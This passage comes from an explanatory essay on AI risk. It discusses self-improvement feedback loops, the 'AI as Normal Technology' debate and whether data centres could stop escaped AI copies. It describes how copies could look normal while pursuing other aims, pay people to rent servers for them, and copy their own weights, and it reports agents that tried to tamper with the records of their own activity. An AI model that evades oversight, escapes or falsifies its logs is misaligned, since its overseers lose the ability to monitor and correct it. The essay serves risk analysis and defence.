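The threshold is as uncertain as the gain. Cunningham and colleagues also mention an estimate that algorithms have become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. That figure would lower the threshold to between 7% and 8%, so a 9% gain would already be enough. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed, which would raise it again. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

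Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calculation very loose and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The gain per point is also probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic says that AI is speeding up the company's work but can't yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that it isn't inevitable that AI will become able to.

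Even a real acceleration might not last or spread. If the code that runs on the chips already uses them at 50% efficiency, AI can at most double their output by improving that code. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". They also think AI could improve very quickly at tasks with a clear score, such as making programs faster, and much more slowly at tasks where success is hard to measure. That would be less dangerous than Good's intelligence explosion, but AI might still improve quickly at computer security, where a program can often check whether an attempt has worked.

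Hardware could also create a feedback loop. Better AI brings in more money, which buys more chips to train even better AI. This loop is slower because it requires new factories and data centres, but it could speed up progress even if r is below 1.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University reject the view of AI behind most of these arguments. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades. They think firms and governments will adopt AI slowly wherever mistakes could do serious harm, because each use needs testing, new rules and reorganized work. People would remain in charge and spend more of their working time controlling AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this the most likely outcome, but not a certain one.

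They also object to treating intelligence as if it were power. A very capable system can do only what its permissions, tools and money allow. A bank doesn't let a brilliant new employee transfer a billion dollars alone, and it can apply the same rule to software. They therefore recommend making society more resilient to failures and attacks, however capable AI turns out to be.

Their view is strongest against the first two arguments. Hundreds of millions of AI workers can't earn money until employers hire them, and AI soldiers can't carry out a coup until an army has bought them. Slow adoption would give people years to notice and correct problems. It would offer much less protection against misuse, since one reckless person can start using a model the day it is released. The feedback loop requires only one adopter, and AI companies have been the fastest to hand their work to AI.

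AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict speed limits apply to AI progress, and that people can count on controlling AI systems whose aims differ from their own. The group, which includes Kokotajlo, can point out that some people adopt AI without waiting for more cautious users to do so. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. Its owner took it down briefly, and millions of people then went on using it. But asking a chatbot questions is very different from letting it run a power station, so the episode doesn't show that people will adopt AI quickly where mistakes can kill.

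The forum reply *AI is not normal technology* objects to comparing AI with earlier inventions, arguing that a slow start doesn't show that a technology will keep behaving like them. AI does some of the research that improves it, which electricity never did. It still accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, since a world with dangerous AI would need strong defences even more.

The two sides disagree most about whether people can control a system without knowing its goals, as a bank controls its employees without knowing theirs. If they can, the danger grows slowly as systems become more capable. But if a capable enough system can get around any check, its expertise in computer security and persuasion matters more than its expertise in all other fields combined.

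### Data centres and copies that nobody ordered

A large population of AI systems needs physical equipment to run on. Based on the earlier estimates of power use, 300 million copies would draw between 3 and 120 gigawatts. Nobody can hide that much equipment, and the people who run it can cut the power.

Neighbours do notice data centres. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition stopped at least 20 projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. But refusing permission for a new data centre is much easier than shutting down one that hospitals and banks depend on. Also, nobody can see from outside what the computers are doing.

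Karnofsky accepts that an off switch would make a takeover harder, but he does not think people should rely on it. Copies working for a company could make everything look normal while pursuing something else. This worry has some basis, because Chan and colleagues report that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with the records of their own activity. Copies could also persuade or pay people to rent servers for them, and those servers would officially belong to an ordinary business.

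Nearly all the estimates of millions of copies are about copies that an operator starts, rather than copies a system makes of itself. The operator chooses how many to run, pays for them and can stop them, provided that someone notices a reason to. To copy itself without its developer's permission, a system has to obtain its own weights, move them to other computers, start running there and keep paying the bills. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found that models have become much better at many of these steps but are still unlikely to manage the whole process in the real world.

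An escaped system could not run on a laptop or other home computer. Kimi K2.6's weights alone would fill the memory of three Nvidia B200 chips, and those of a model with ten trillion weights would fill 27. Running a thousand copies of Kimi, each writing at ten times human thinking speed, would cost over $10 million a year at list prices, so the system would have to earn or steal the money. A medium-sized company could afford that much computing, and a few hundred rented chips would not stand out among millions.

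Escaped copies would therefore start as a small group, far fewer than in Karnofsky's argument. He worries that their numbers could grow, especially in a world that has plenty of computing power but deliberately runs few AI systems. There, the first copies could make money, rent servers to run more copies, and repeat the process with little competition from other AI. In a world already full of AI workers, escaped copies would have to compete with legitimate ones for customers and chips, and the legitimate copies could help look for them.

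Chan and colleagues propose running risky tests on computers with no connection to the outside world. They also want data-centre operators and AI companies to prepare ways to pause particular AI research jobs, so that nobody has to choose between doing nothing and cutting power to a whole building. Somebody outside the company would need to know which jobs are running. Chan and colleagues say that current reporting laws either don't properly cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what companies must report.
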